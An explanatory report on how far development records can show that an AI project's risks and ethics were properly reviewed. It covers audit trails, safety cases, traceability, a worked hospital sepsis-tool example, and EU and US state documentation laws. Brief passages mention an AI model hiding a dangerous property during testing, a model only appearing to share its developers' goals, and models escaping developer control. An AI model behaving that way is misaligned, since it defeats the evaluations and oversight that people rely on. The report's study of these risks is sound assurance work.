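# Can documentation show that an AI project's risks and ethics were properly reviewed?

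## What would it mean to verify a risk assessment or an ethics review?

In AI development, a risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm a system could do, how likely that harm is and which safeguards the system needs. Risk here usually has its engineering meaning, which is some product of a harm's severity and probability (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*). In an ethics review, people deliberate on whether a project, or a choice within it, is acceptable, and on what conditions. For a hospital tool that ranks emergency patients, a risk assessment would include an estimate of how often the tool sends a seriously ill person to the back of the queue. An ethics review would address whether software should rank patients at all, and whether the hospital must tell patients that it uses software to rank them.

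Risk assessments and ethics reviews both leave traces in development records. A development record is any document, log or message created while a company plans, builds, tests and releases an AI system. Examples include test results, meeting minutes, chat messages and sign-offs, which are the recorded approvals of a named person or body. A contemporaneous record is one made when the event happened rather than pieced together afterwards.

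Developers also write for readers outside the company. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a system reaches a danger threshold. A risk report is the developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. A safety case is more demanding because it must be a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Full safety cases are still a goal even at the largest companies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines from September 2026, calls them a "north star". In the meantime, the company wants structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward) run continues.

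People who might want to verify a risk assessment or ethics review include regulators, auditors, courts, customers and journalists. Here, an outside reviewer is anyone who judges a developer's safety work but isn't employed by the developer, whether or not their title is auditor. Outside reviewers often have only documents to work from. A document-only review uses only written material, without interviews, access to the system or new tests. The documents may also contain redactions, meaning that the developer removed material before sharing them.

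### From principles to verifiable claims

The modern form of the question goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), an April 2020 report with 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethics principles, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". The report argued that the principles were not binding and that outsiders could not tell whether a company acted on them. It compared AI with aviation, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions surrounding the industry, rather than the company's publicity about safety.

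"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" calls for verifiable claims in place of bare principles. It defines these as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. This standard is deliberately weaker than formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Nobody can prove mathematically that a committee thought hard. The paper's examples of what developers promise range from the fairly testable (following a stated protocol for using data) to the almost untestable (acting in line with society's interests). It says most such claims were too vague to assess with the information then public, and a footnote acknowledges that some important claims can never be verified.

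The report proposed ten mechanisms across institutions, software and hardware. The most relevant here is the audit trail, a traceable log of the steps people took in designing, building, testing and running a system. Airliners have had a similar tool, the flight data recorder, for decades. AI had no comparable standard, and Brundage and colleagues asked standards bodies to write one for safety-critical uses. The trail could run from the first definition of the problem to the analysis of an accident. Its natural reader would be a third-party auditor with privileged access to material the developer has good reason not to publish.

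Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) explicitly included risk assessments in the audit trail in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a shorter follow-up in the journal *Science*. They expected developers to record the sources of their training data and the results of their benefit and risk assessments before deployment. They wrote that developers must follow best practices "and be seen to follow them". They also set two conditions for auditing, that people trust the auditors and that developers face consequences for failing an audit. Their mechanisms mostly leave out developers' motives, a sizeable omission for ethics reviews, where people often suspect that the company had already made up its mind. The later *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes access in its definition, so an assessment without deep, secure access to non-public information would not count as a frontier AI audit.

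### Six claims in one sentence

Suppose a developer states that its new model "passed a risk and ethics review before release". This sounds like one verifiable claim, but a reader may take away as many as six:

- a review took place;
- it came before the decision it was supposed to inform;
- competent and independent people did it, with the real facts in front of them;
- their reasoning was sound;
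- the developer carried out the conditions they set;
- the system is acceptably safe.

Any of these can hold while the next one down fails, and documents bear on them very unequally.

Documents can most easily show whether a review took place, which can be worth checking. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, an article on an investigation by The New Yorker, OpenAI's chief executive allegedly told its board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for the documentation and reportedly found that the most controversial features had not been approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the reporter Keach Hagey, reports that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved only one of three enhancements to GPT-4.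 Both are second-hand accounts of what insiders said, but the method was sound, because Toner could check the claim by asking for the approvals, without having to judge the features herself.

Sometimes people dispute whether a review was needed at all. In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the internal safety board. A file without a review may be in order if an exemption applied, so in such a case an outsider should ask to see the lawyers' advice.

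Documents can also show whether a review came before the decision it was meant to inform, if they record the dates of both. Companies often decide in practice some time before anyone signs, so a review that ends just before a launch, when the announcement is written and customers are waiting, may come too late to influence the release. A project can also involve several decisions that a review should precede. OpenAI's guidelines, for example, concern whether to continue a training run, a decision made well before any release.

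Documents can only partly show whether a committee was competent, independent and properly informed. They can establish who attended, whom the members reported to and what material they received, but not what the members made of it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes the same limit in a much simpler case, constructed for teaching, in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. Even a complete set of logs cannot establish what the approver understood. Checking whether a committee had the real facts is a separate problem, because it requires records the committee may never have seen, such as the raw test results behind the summary it received.

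If an argument is written out in full, anyone who can follow it can check the reasoning from the document alone. The best-known format safety engineers use for this, called claims, arguments and evidence, requires the writer to state each assertion, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. An outsider can then find a missing step without visiting the company. But even if the reasoning holds up, the premises may be false, and the decision may have been made for other reasons.

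The review's own file can't show whether the developer carried out the conditions, because that happens after the review. The evidence has to come from later records, and Zhao notes that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. Conditions also tend to cover every case, so one authenticated exception is enough to show that a condition such as "A person approves every external email" was not met. To support the claim that it was met, an auditor needs evidence that the logs captured every email in the period and that a person approved each one.

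Documents are only indirect evidence of safety itself. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, a study of organisations in general, Rae and Provan (2019) separate safety work, the activities whose purpose is to manage safety, from the actual prevention of injury. They argue that prevention is extremely hard to measure, so evidence of safety work takes its place. A complete file of reviews is evidence of safety work, but it does not establish that a project is safe. Nor does legal compliance. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a provider may satisfy a statute through documentation and self-attestation while an independent party still has no feasible way to check the underlying claim.

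Stating each of these claims in auditable form keeps them from being confused. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if somebody has fixed four things before opening the files: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the obtainable records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" does not meet these conditions. "The four members of the safety board approved this version of the model, under the framework then in force, before the release decision of 1 March" could qualify if it also specifies the minutes and the release log as the records that will settle it. The auditor then finds the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, and if it is undecidable, names the missing record.

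To be confident in the whole sentence, a reader has to be confident in every part of it, and overall confidence falls quickly as parts are added. In a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to be 95% confident in the overall claim. By the same arithmetic, an outsider who is 90% sure of each of the first five claims above, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure of all five. Real claims are rarely independent, and Barrett and colleagues warn that other argument structures could do better.

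### What a record is worth

How far, then, should one record move a reader who does not know whether the review behind it was proper? Two quantities decide it: the chance of seeing the record if the review was proper, and the chance of seeing it if the review was not. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule turns it into an update:

odds after seeing the record = odds before × likelihood ratio

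In safety engineering, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) likewise insist in *Assurance 2.0* that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its opposite, an idea they trace to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good's original measure of the weight of evidence was the logarithm of this same ratio. In one of their examples, a team validates its means of judging test results against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the validation may look like solid evidence but is no guide to the changed parts. In the same way, a careful risk assessment of last year's AI model is no guide to what has changed since.

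Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 200 projects had a proper review and 100 did not. Of the projects with a proper review, 95% have a signed form on file. Because the form is quick to fill in, 60% of the others have one too. An outsider who finds a form should then be 61% confident that the review was proper (95 out of 155), only slightly above the initial 50%. Of the 45 projects without a form, only 5 had a proper review, so an outsider who finds no form should be 11% confident.

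If the record were instead something that only 5% of improper reviews leave behind, finding it would raise confidence to 95%. A third kind of record is uncommon even after good reviews but almost unknown after bad ones. Finding one is strong evidence that the review was proper, though failing to find one is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

| Record (invented figures) | Left by proper reviews | Left by improper reviews | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
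|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed form | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Record that is hard to fake | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Rare but telling record | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The harder a record is to produce without doing the review, the better evidence it is that the review happened. A ticked box is easy to fake. Raw test output with the failures left in is harder to invent, and so is an exchange in which a reviewer objects, an engineer answers and the design changes a week later. A record can also become weaker evidence over time. Once outsiders are known to ask for a particular document, people who skipped the review have a reason to produce it, and the 5% in the second row starts to rise towards the 60% in the first. Length and polish are already weaker evidence, now that a language model can draft a thoughtful-looking memo in a minute.

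Additional signed forms add less confidence when they aren't independent. Three truly independent forms would raise confidence from even odds to about 80%, but three generated from one template would raise it only to 61%, the same as a single form. Some evidence has a likelihood ratio of exactly one, so it shouldn't change confidence at all. Seth and Sankarapu describe a model that hides a dangerous property during testing. It leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had the property, so no number of such test reports can distinguish the two. However, they consider behavioural testing often adequate for narrower properties, such as demographic bias.

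Nobody knows the true percentages for any real company. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these judgements and recommend rough grades of low, medium and high, which are enough to make a reader ask what the file would look like if nobody had done the work. Two readers who start with very different views will still disagree after seeing the signed form, since someone who was 20% confident becomes 28% confident and someone who was 80% confident becomes 86% confident.

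Missing documents need more care than the table suggests. A missing form counts as evidence only if it is missing from the company's files, not just from the documents the company handed over. When the breach is an absence, such as a permission that nobody gave, Zhao's decision rule therefore requires the log that should hold it to be complete for the period. Toner sat on the board and could ask for the panel's papers, but a customer with a redacted report cannot tell whether a review never happened or the developer chose not to show it.

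## Which records would an outsider need?

An outsider can tell that a record is missing only if they know which records should exist. Before asking a developer for anything, they therefore need a list of the records that a properly reviewed project produces. The records below are drawn from safety engineering and from proposals for auditing AI, and are listed in roughly the order a project would produce them.

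### From purpose statement to incident log

A purpose statement sets out what the system is for, who will use it and why the developer wants to build it. It helps show that reviewers had the real facts, because risk depends on use. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that the same algorithm could identify cats or tumours. If the statement is missing, the reviewers may have assessed the system before anyone had settled its use, or the developer may have written a description afterwards to fit whatever it had tested.

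An outsider would also need the threat model and the risk register. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, and how. A risk register, close to what safety engineers call a hazard log, lists each potential source of harm with its likelihood, its severity and the measures against it. It should also name a "risk owner", who answers for the residual risk that remains after those measures. The risk owner decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Both records help show that the reasoning was sound, since an outsider can compare them with accidents that similar systems have already had. A project with test results but no register may have tested only what was easy to test. If a register gained no entries during a year of development, that suggests nobody used it.

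The evaluation plan fixes the tests, the data and the pass mark before anyone has seen a result. It is good evidence of sound reasoning because it shows the system could have failed. Without a plan, a team can choose the pass mark after seeing the score. Safety engineers usually define in advance how much risk they will tolerate. Raji and colleagues thought ethics could have similar thresholds, such as a limit on how much a classifier's performance may differ between groups of people, but they called this a challenging problem.

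Raw results are the complete output of the tests, including failures and abandoned runs. They are the most direct evidence of safety in the file before launch, and an outsider also needs them to check the summary that the reviewers received. Abandoned runs matter because repeating a test gives a system that should fail more chances to pass by luck. Suppose such a system has a 20% chance of passing each time. If the team runs the test five times on fresh data and files only the best run, it has a 67% chance of having a pass to file (1 − 0.8⁵). When a developer has kept the summary but not the raw results, an outsider can't rule out that this happened.

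Review minutes should record who attended, what they had read, what they objected to and what answers they got. These details help show that a review took place and that the reviewers were independent. Under AI Verify, a 2025 testing framework from Singapore that companies can use to assess their own systems, reviewers should not be the people who train and deploy the model. An outsider can check this by comparing the names in the minutes with the names of those people. Minutes that contain only the word "approved" are little better than a signed form. If there are no minutes, the review may have been a formality or an informal chat.

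The decision memo records who decided what, for which version and use, and why. An outsider compares the dates of all earlier records with the memo's date, so without the memo it is hard to show that the review came before the decision. A missing memo can also mean that nobody wanted to take responsibility for the decision, or that the real decision was made elsewhere.

If the approval carried conditions, the file should contain the reviewers' exact wording of each one and proof that the developer later met it. Without that proof, an outsider can tell what the reviewers required but not whether the developer did it.

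A waiver is permission to depart from a rule in a particular case, ideally with an expiry date. Waivers show whether a missing safeguard was a breach or an approved exception. They are often a good sign, even though they can look damaging, because people ask for permission only when they take the rules seriously. A company with strict rules, tight deadlines and no waivers may be ignoring its rules.

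The change history shows what changed between the version reviewers saw and the version on sale. Without it, an outsider can't tell whether claims about the review apply to the current system or only to an older version. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), which draws on public comments to the US telecommunications agency, cites one commenter who wanted deployers to record what they deployed, what had changed since development and any issues they met.

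The last record is the incident log, the only one on the list in which an outsider can compare what the reviewers expected with what happened in use. It is relevant to whether the system is acceptably safe. An empty log could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was looking, so an outsider also needs evidence of monitoring. Harm can come to light late, and NTIA agreed that developers should keep their documentation for some years after a system is retired. Commenters' suggestions included three years and at least seven years.

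### Following one hazard through the file

Good documents can still fail to support a claim if nobody can follow a hazard from one to the next. Safety engineers address this with traceability, the practice of keeping explicit links between items in different records. Each hazard links to a requirement that should control it, the requirement to a test, the test to a result, and the result to a decision.

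IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, is one source of this discipline. *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation* (2016) describes an industrial control project certified under it. The project's engineers must maintain links between documents, especially between requirements and test cases. Before they change the software, they also fill in a form analysing the likely impact, and six of its 13 questions explicitly ask for links to other documents.

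*Why and How Your Traceability Should Evolve* (2020) describes a car project in which a safety analyst working on automatic braking notices that a transmission delay could make the car detect an object late and collide at medium speed. A colleague turns this hazard into a safety goal about delays and links the goal to the interface that carries data on the vehicle and the object. That interface links to a signal for relative velocity, which one component produces and the brake controller uses. Anyone who later asks what the team did about late detection can follow the links from the hazard to the component.

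The links should work in both directions, as NASA requires for its software. An outsider can then follow them forwards from a hazard to find out whether anyone tested for it, or backwards from a feature or test to find out why it exists. Tracing backwards may also reveal a feature that no requirement called for and no reviewer considered.

Links also go out of date, because a change to the code can leave them pointing to the wrong thing. Rahimi and Cleland-Huang (2017) warn in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* that outdated links can invalidate the safety argument that rests on them. In *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2023) blame the problem on the gap between safety analysis and development. One remedy, from Schlathölter's *ReqToCode* (2026), is to put a marker for each requirement in the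 code itself so that every build checks the links automatically.

Even regulated industries often keep poor traceability records. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2013), Mader, Jones and colleagues examined ten submissions to the US medical regulator and concluded that the traceability information companies submit is often weak, "casting doubt rather than confidence". The organisers of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, reported missing and redundant traceability links in car, aviation, medical and space projects.

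A trained AI model usually has no separate part that handles one hazard, as a brake controller does in a car. Raji and colleagues cite the rule of thumb that changing anything changes everything. A car engineer can sometimes retest only the parts that a change affects, but an AI developer who retrains a model has to rerun the tests for every hazard or accept that the old results may no longer hold.

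### Why the evidence should be enough

Traceability shows which test belongs to which hazard, and a safety case adds the argument for why passing that test makes the hazard acceptable. It starts with a top-level claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe for use in this hospital". The writer divides this claim into smaller ones and argues that they are jointly sufficient, then repeats the process until each claim is narrow enough to rest on evidence such as a test result.

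Feakins and colleagues work through an example for an advanced AI model. Their top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this claim by hazard. The model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it might only appear to share its developers' goals. They then make claims for each hazard about controls during development, at release and afterwards, and put the evidence under those claims. They criticise another published template for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. A reader has to guess why those tests are enough.

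The records an outsider should request also depend on the kind of safety argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparative arguments, in which a developer argues that a system is safe because it is no worse than some baseline. To check such an argument, an outsider needs the results for both the baseline and the new system.

British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in other industries have since treated them as documents to build up from the start of a project. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI literature mostly treats them as a justification written at the point of release, when the developer argues that tests have found nothing dangerous. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout the design, and that test flights are only one step in showing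 it. The AI researchers they criticise had deliberately limited themselves to release decisions, and said their approach could be adapted to training. The objection still matters to an outsider who has only documents, because a case first written in launch week is a reconstruction. The outsider should check its account against older records, since it may be what safety engineers call "paper safety", an argument that approves a decision without properly examining it.

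### One release from start to finish

Take the hospital tool that ranks emergency patients, with invented details. The developer states: "We tested version 3.2 for missed sepsis before launch, and our safety board approved it on one condition." Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients who have it cannot wait. These records would support the statement:

| Date | Record | Content |
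|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Risk register | Hazard 7: the tool puts a patient with sepsis in the lowest-urgency group |
| 26 January | Evaluation plan | Requirement: this may happen to at most 1% of patients with sepsis. Test: 2,000 past cases |
| 9 February | Raw results, version 3.2.0 | The tool misplaced 10 of 2,000 patients (0.5%). Eight of them were among the 400 aged 80 or over |
| 16 February | Board minutes | A specialist in older patients objects that their rate is 2% |
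| 18 February | Decision memo | Approval, on condition that the tool sends everyone aged 80 or over straight to a nurse |
| 25 February | Change history | Version 3.2.1 adds this rule and leaves the ranking model as it was |
| 26 February | Completion test, version 3.2.1 | All 400 older patients go to a nurse |
| 2 March | Release log | The hospital switches on version 3.2.1 |

An outsider can follow hazard 7 from the first row to the last. The overall result was a comfortable pass, so a board that saw only the summary would have had no reason to object. Only the raw results show the problem with older patients. The minutes show that a reviewer noticed it, and the next three records show that her objection changed the product.

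Without the evaluation plan, the developer's statement would still be true word for word, because the remaining records show a test for missed sepsis dated before the launch. But an outsider could no longer conclude that the tool passed a test it might have failed. The team could have settled on the 1% limit after seeing the 0.5% result. It could also have tried several sets of past cases and kept the one with the best result, which would make 0.5% too low an estimate of missed sepsis.

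An outsider who has the plan but not the change history can't conclude that the sepsis result applies to the tool that patients will encounter. The test for missed sepsis used version 3.2.0, but the hospital runs version 3.2.1, and somebody might have retrained the ranking model between the two versions. The outsider still has evidence that the condition was met and the new rule was in place at launch, because the completion test used version 3.2.1.

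If both records are missing, the outsider knows only that the developer tested some version against some standard, and that the board set a condition which the developer built in. A reader would conclude much more from the original statement.

Even the complete chain covers only one hazard and ends on launch day. An outsider would need the hospital's own logs to learn whether every patient over 80 reached a nurse in March.

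### Three proposals for AI

Raji and colleagues designed a five-stage audit for a company's own staff to carry out before launch. In scoping, the auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact. In mapping, they record who is involved and begin a systematic list of ways the design could fail. In the third stage, they use a checklist to collect the product team's documents, and in the fourth they test the system with inputs meant to make it misbehave. Finally, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on a plan to reduce the risks.

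All of this goes into a design history file. The paper takes the idea from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must document each stage of design, review and change. It applies the process to two hypothetical products. A smile detector for photo booths could go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, while a tool for predicting child abuse might be delayed or cancelled.

For the sepsis tool, this audit would produce most of the chain in the table. Its weakness for an outsider is that the auditors work for the developer and report mainly to colleagues. When documents are missing, the auditors may have the product team write them after the fact, or may write them themselves. This is sensible for a company that wants to improve, but the file may then mix reconstructions with records made at the time, so each document needs the date it was written.

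In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) start from English administrative law. Judges reviewing a public body's decision generally ask whether the process was proper, not whether the decision was right. They check whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and avoided even the appearance of bias. Cobbe and colleagues apply this approach to automated decisions in any sector, and divide a system's life into 12 steps, from procurement and problem definition to audit and disclosure.

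Their list starts earlier than many others, with board minutes and consultants' reports on why an organisation wanted the system. It also continues into daily use, where they insist on recording what actually happens, because staff often depart from written procedures. They don't provide a fixed set of documents, so each organisation has to work out who might hold it to account and what those people would need. A company that wants to disclose little can therefore argue that little is appropriate.

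AI Verify is much more specific. For each of 11 principles, it lists the desired outcomes, the steps towards them and the documentary evidence for each step, and the company ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A". Some of the evidence would be very useful to an outsider. A company should keep the reasons for tolerating residual risks, and a log of when and how it deployed each model. It should store the risk assessment with the model, include a plan to halt if the risk is unacceptable, and bring the assessment up in a review before deployment.

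Other items require much less evidence. A company can show independent oversight with a documented strategy for maintaining it. It can show pre-launch review by having implemented a systematic review process, and AI Verify suggests something like a procedure manual as evidence. The sepsis tool's developer could tick "Yes" to both without producing the minutes of 16 February. An outsider who receives a completed checklist should therefore use it as an index and ask for the project's own record supporting each "Yes".

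### What came after them

Newer proposals have followed the older ones, but there is still no established practice. In *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), Verma, Padh and Thelisson build on both Raji and Cobbe. They report that AI developers still tend to see documentation as time-consuming, optional and unnecessary, and that outsiders rarely find internal audits credible, partly because companies seldom share the results.

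The most concrete successor is a working prototype described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The researchers observe that published summaries of a model describe it at a single moment, while the tools engineers use to track experiments often leave out who approved a change and why. Their free software records both kinds of information in one chronological log that exposes later edits. It logs training runs and deployments automatically, and people add approvals, waivers and formal statements by hand, giving their reasons, the version concerned and any limits on its use. An organisation could also require every deployment to have a matching approval earlier in the log, so that a computer could check the order of events across thousands of releases.

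Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the log with an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could look up which version was live, which instructions it was running on and who had approved the rollout, instead of searching through emails and settings files. They would still have to interview staff to find out why this customer got bad advice, because the log records the order of events, not their causes. Its value also depends on what people enter, since it would store an approval whose only stated reason is "looks fine" as securely as a careful one. The researchers have shown that the software works, but leave the question of whether such logs change anyone's behaviour to future field studies.

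### Fewer records, better chosen

Cobbe and colleagues propose that the information recorded and disclosed should be relevant to the people asking, accurate and complete, proportionate to the scrutiny required, and comprehensible to those who will read it. They warn that too much information can make a process harder to understand, and a system in continuous use can generate millions of log entries. Companies sometimes flood readers on purpose, and sometimes they just haven't thought about what readers need. A partial file can also mislead readers about where a problem lies.

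For a claim like the one about sepsis, an outsider mainly needs five records: the evaluation plan, the raw results, the minutes, the proof that the developer met the conditions, and the change history. Together they show what would have counted as failure, what happened, who objected, how the developer responded, and whether the result applies to the product on sale. The purpose statement and the risk register are short, so adding them takes little effort. The outsider can then ask for more wherever these records conflict.

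The most informative passages in this small set are often about things that didn't go to plan, such as alternatives the team rejected. Cobbe and colleagues want developers to record the options they dismissed when collecting data, and AI Verify includes the "challenger" models that a team built and compared before choosing one. A team that only wanted approval has little reason to build a second model or explain in detail why the rejected one was worse.

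Dissent is informative for a similar reason. Anyone who raises a convincing objection has understood the system well enough to find a real weakness in it, which is much of the work of a review. A lack of dissent is weak evidence about any one project, because some systems are fine and some boards agree, but it becomes stronger evidence over many projects. If a serious board would object to one project in ten, it would have about a 4% chance of approving 30 in a row without an objection (0.9³⁰). An outsider who finds such a run should ask whether the board objects in private, or sees only projects whose problems have already been fixed, before concluding that it approves everything.

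A changed decision is even harder to fake, because it leaves traces outside the review file. When the board added its condition to the sepsis tool, engineers had to write new code, testers had to run another test, and the hospital had to make sure a nurse was available. Somebody who invented the objection afterwards would also have to fake the records of that work, including the hospital's.

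## What must developers now write down, keep and show?

Outsiders can't insist on every record that good practice recommends, only on those that a law requires or a developer has promised. As of December 2026, the binding rules come mainly from the European Union and three American states. The EU regulates AI systems according to their use, so its rules would cover the hospital's sepsis tool, and it has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. California, New York and Illinois regulate only companies that train the largest models, and their rules mainly address catastrophic risks.

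### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed record-keeping rules for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or ranking emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need outside certification under laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. The rules for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Until those dates, the Act doesn't oblige anyone to keep the records described below.

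Once the rules apply, the provider (the company that sells the system or puts it into service under its own name) must run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. Article 9 requires it to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and judge whether the risk left after its safeguards is acceptable. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it defined in advance, which is close to a legal duty to have an evaluation plan.

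The results go into the technical documentation. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation* sets out, the provider must draw this up before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the intended purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the risk management process, the test logs and any relevant changes during the system's life. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Providers also need a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for matters such as design control, testing and incident reporting. It must also state what managers and staff are accountable for.

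Under these rules, the sepsis tool's file would need some equivalent of the risk register, the evaluation plan, the raw results and the change history. The Act doesn't require the board minutes of 16 February, so the file could show the rule for patients aged 80 or over without showing that it was added only after a specialist objected.

Under *Article 18* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the provider must keep the technical documentation and the quality management documents available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. High-risk systems must also log events automatically, but these logs must be kept for only at least six months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*. If a regulator investigates missed sepsis cases two years after launch, the test reports should still be available, but the logs of how the tool handled its first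 patients may no longer exist.

Regulators can demand this documentation, and can fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Under the 2026 changes, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the regulator. The public can see only a short entry in an EU database. For most Annex III uses, the provider itself checks that the system complies and signs a declaration that it does. Some biometric systems and many Annex I products need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved for the task.

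Some systems will not have a full documentation file. The provider of a system already on the market when the new rules start must comply only after a significant change to its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without one. A private hospital that starts using the sepsis tool in March 2027 could use the unchanged version for years under this exemption, at least under the rules for Annex III systems. Smaller companies can supply the technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

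A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk, even though Annex III lists the use. It must then write down its assessment before launch and give it to the authorities if they ask. The original Act required a short summary of the provider's reasons in the public database. The 2026 regulation removed that requirement, so outsiders can learn that a provider claimed an exemption but can no longer see a summary of its reasons.

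The fundamental-rights impact assessment is the closest the Act comes to requiring an ethics review. The organisation using the system, called the deployer, must carry it out, not the developer. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then notify the regulator of the results.

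A hospital's assessment would therefore cover patients wrongly placed at the back of the queue, but the hospital wouldn't have to explain why software should rank patients at all. The 2026 changes also let deployers refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating it, so an outsider may need both documents to follow the reasoning.

### General-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies with older models have until August 2027. The 2026 regulation didn't postpone them, because duties that it doesn't specifically address keep their original dates, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these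 models. Most open-source models are exempt from this duty. The public receives only a summary of the training content.

Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must test how the model behaves under attack, assess and reduce the risks, and document and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to do this in more detail than the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that summer. Companies can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but according to the 2026 regulation, codes don't create a legal presumption of compliance.

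Signatories write a safety framework and then a Model Report for each model. They must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if they supply an interim version. In the report, they must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how they decided to proceed. No other instrument covered here comes as close to requiring a safety case and a decision memo.

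The report must also contain at least five randomly selected inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples won't reveal a rare failure, but officials see some material that the company didn't choose. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company couldn't find a qualified evaluator after searching. Signatories keep their supporting documentation, including a record of key decisions about risk, for ten years. They publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

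The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand a model's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint experts to do so. A company that withholds documents or supplies misleading ones risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

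The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office stronger powers over certain AI systems, including chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can ask for information by simple request, which a company may decline, or require it by formal decision. They can also order a company to retain any documents needed to assess compliance. This may be the most useful power for an investigator, because it can preserve minutes and messages that no other rule requires a company to keep. These powers cover the chatbot as a product, while the model itself remains under Articles 91 and 92.

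### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the replacement "very light-touch". New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, but some of its duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as built on the same core template.

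The template covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. None of the three laws would cover the sepsis tool.

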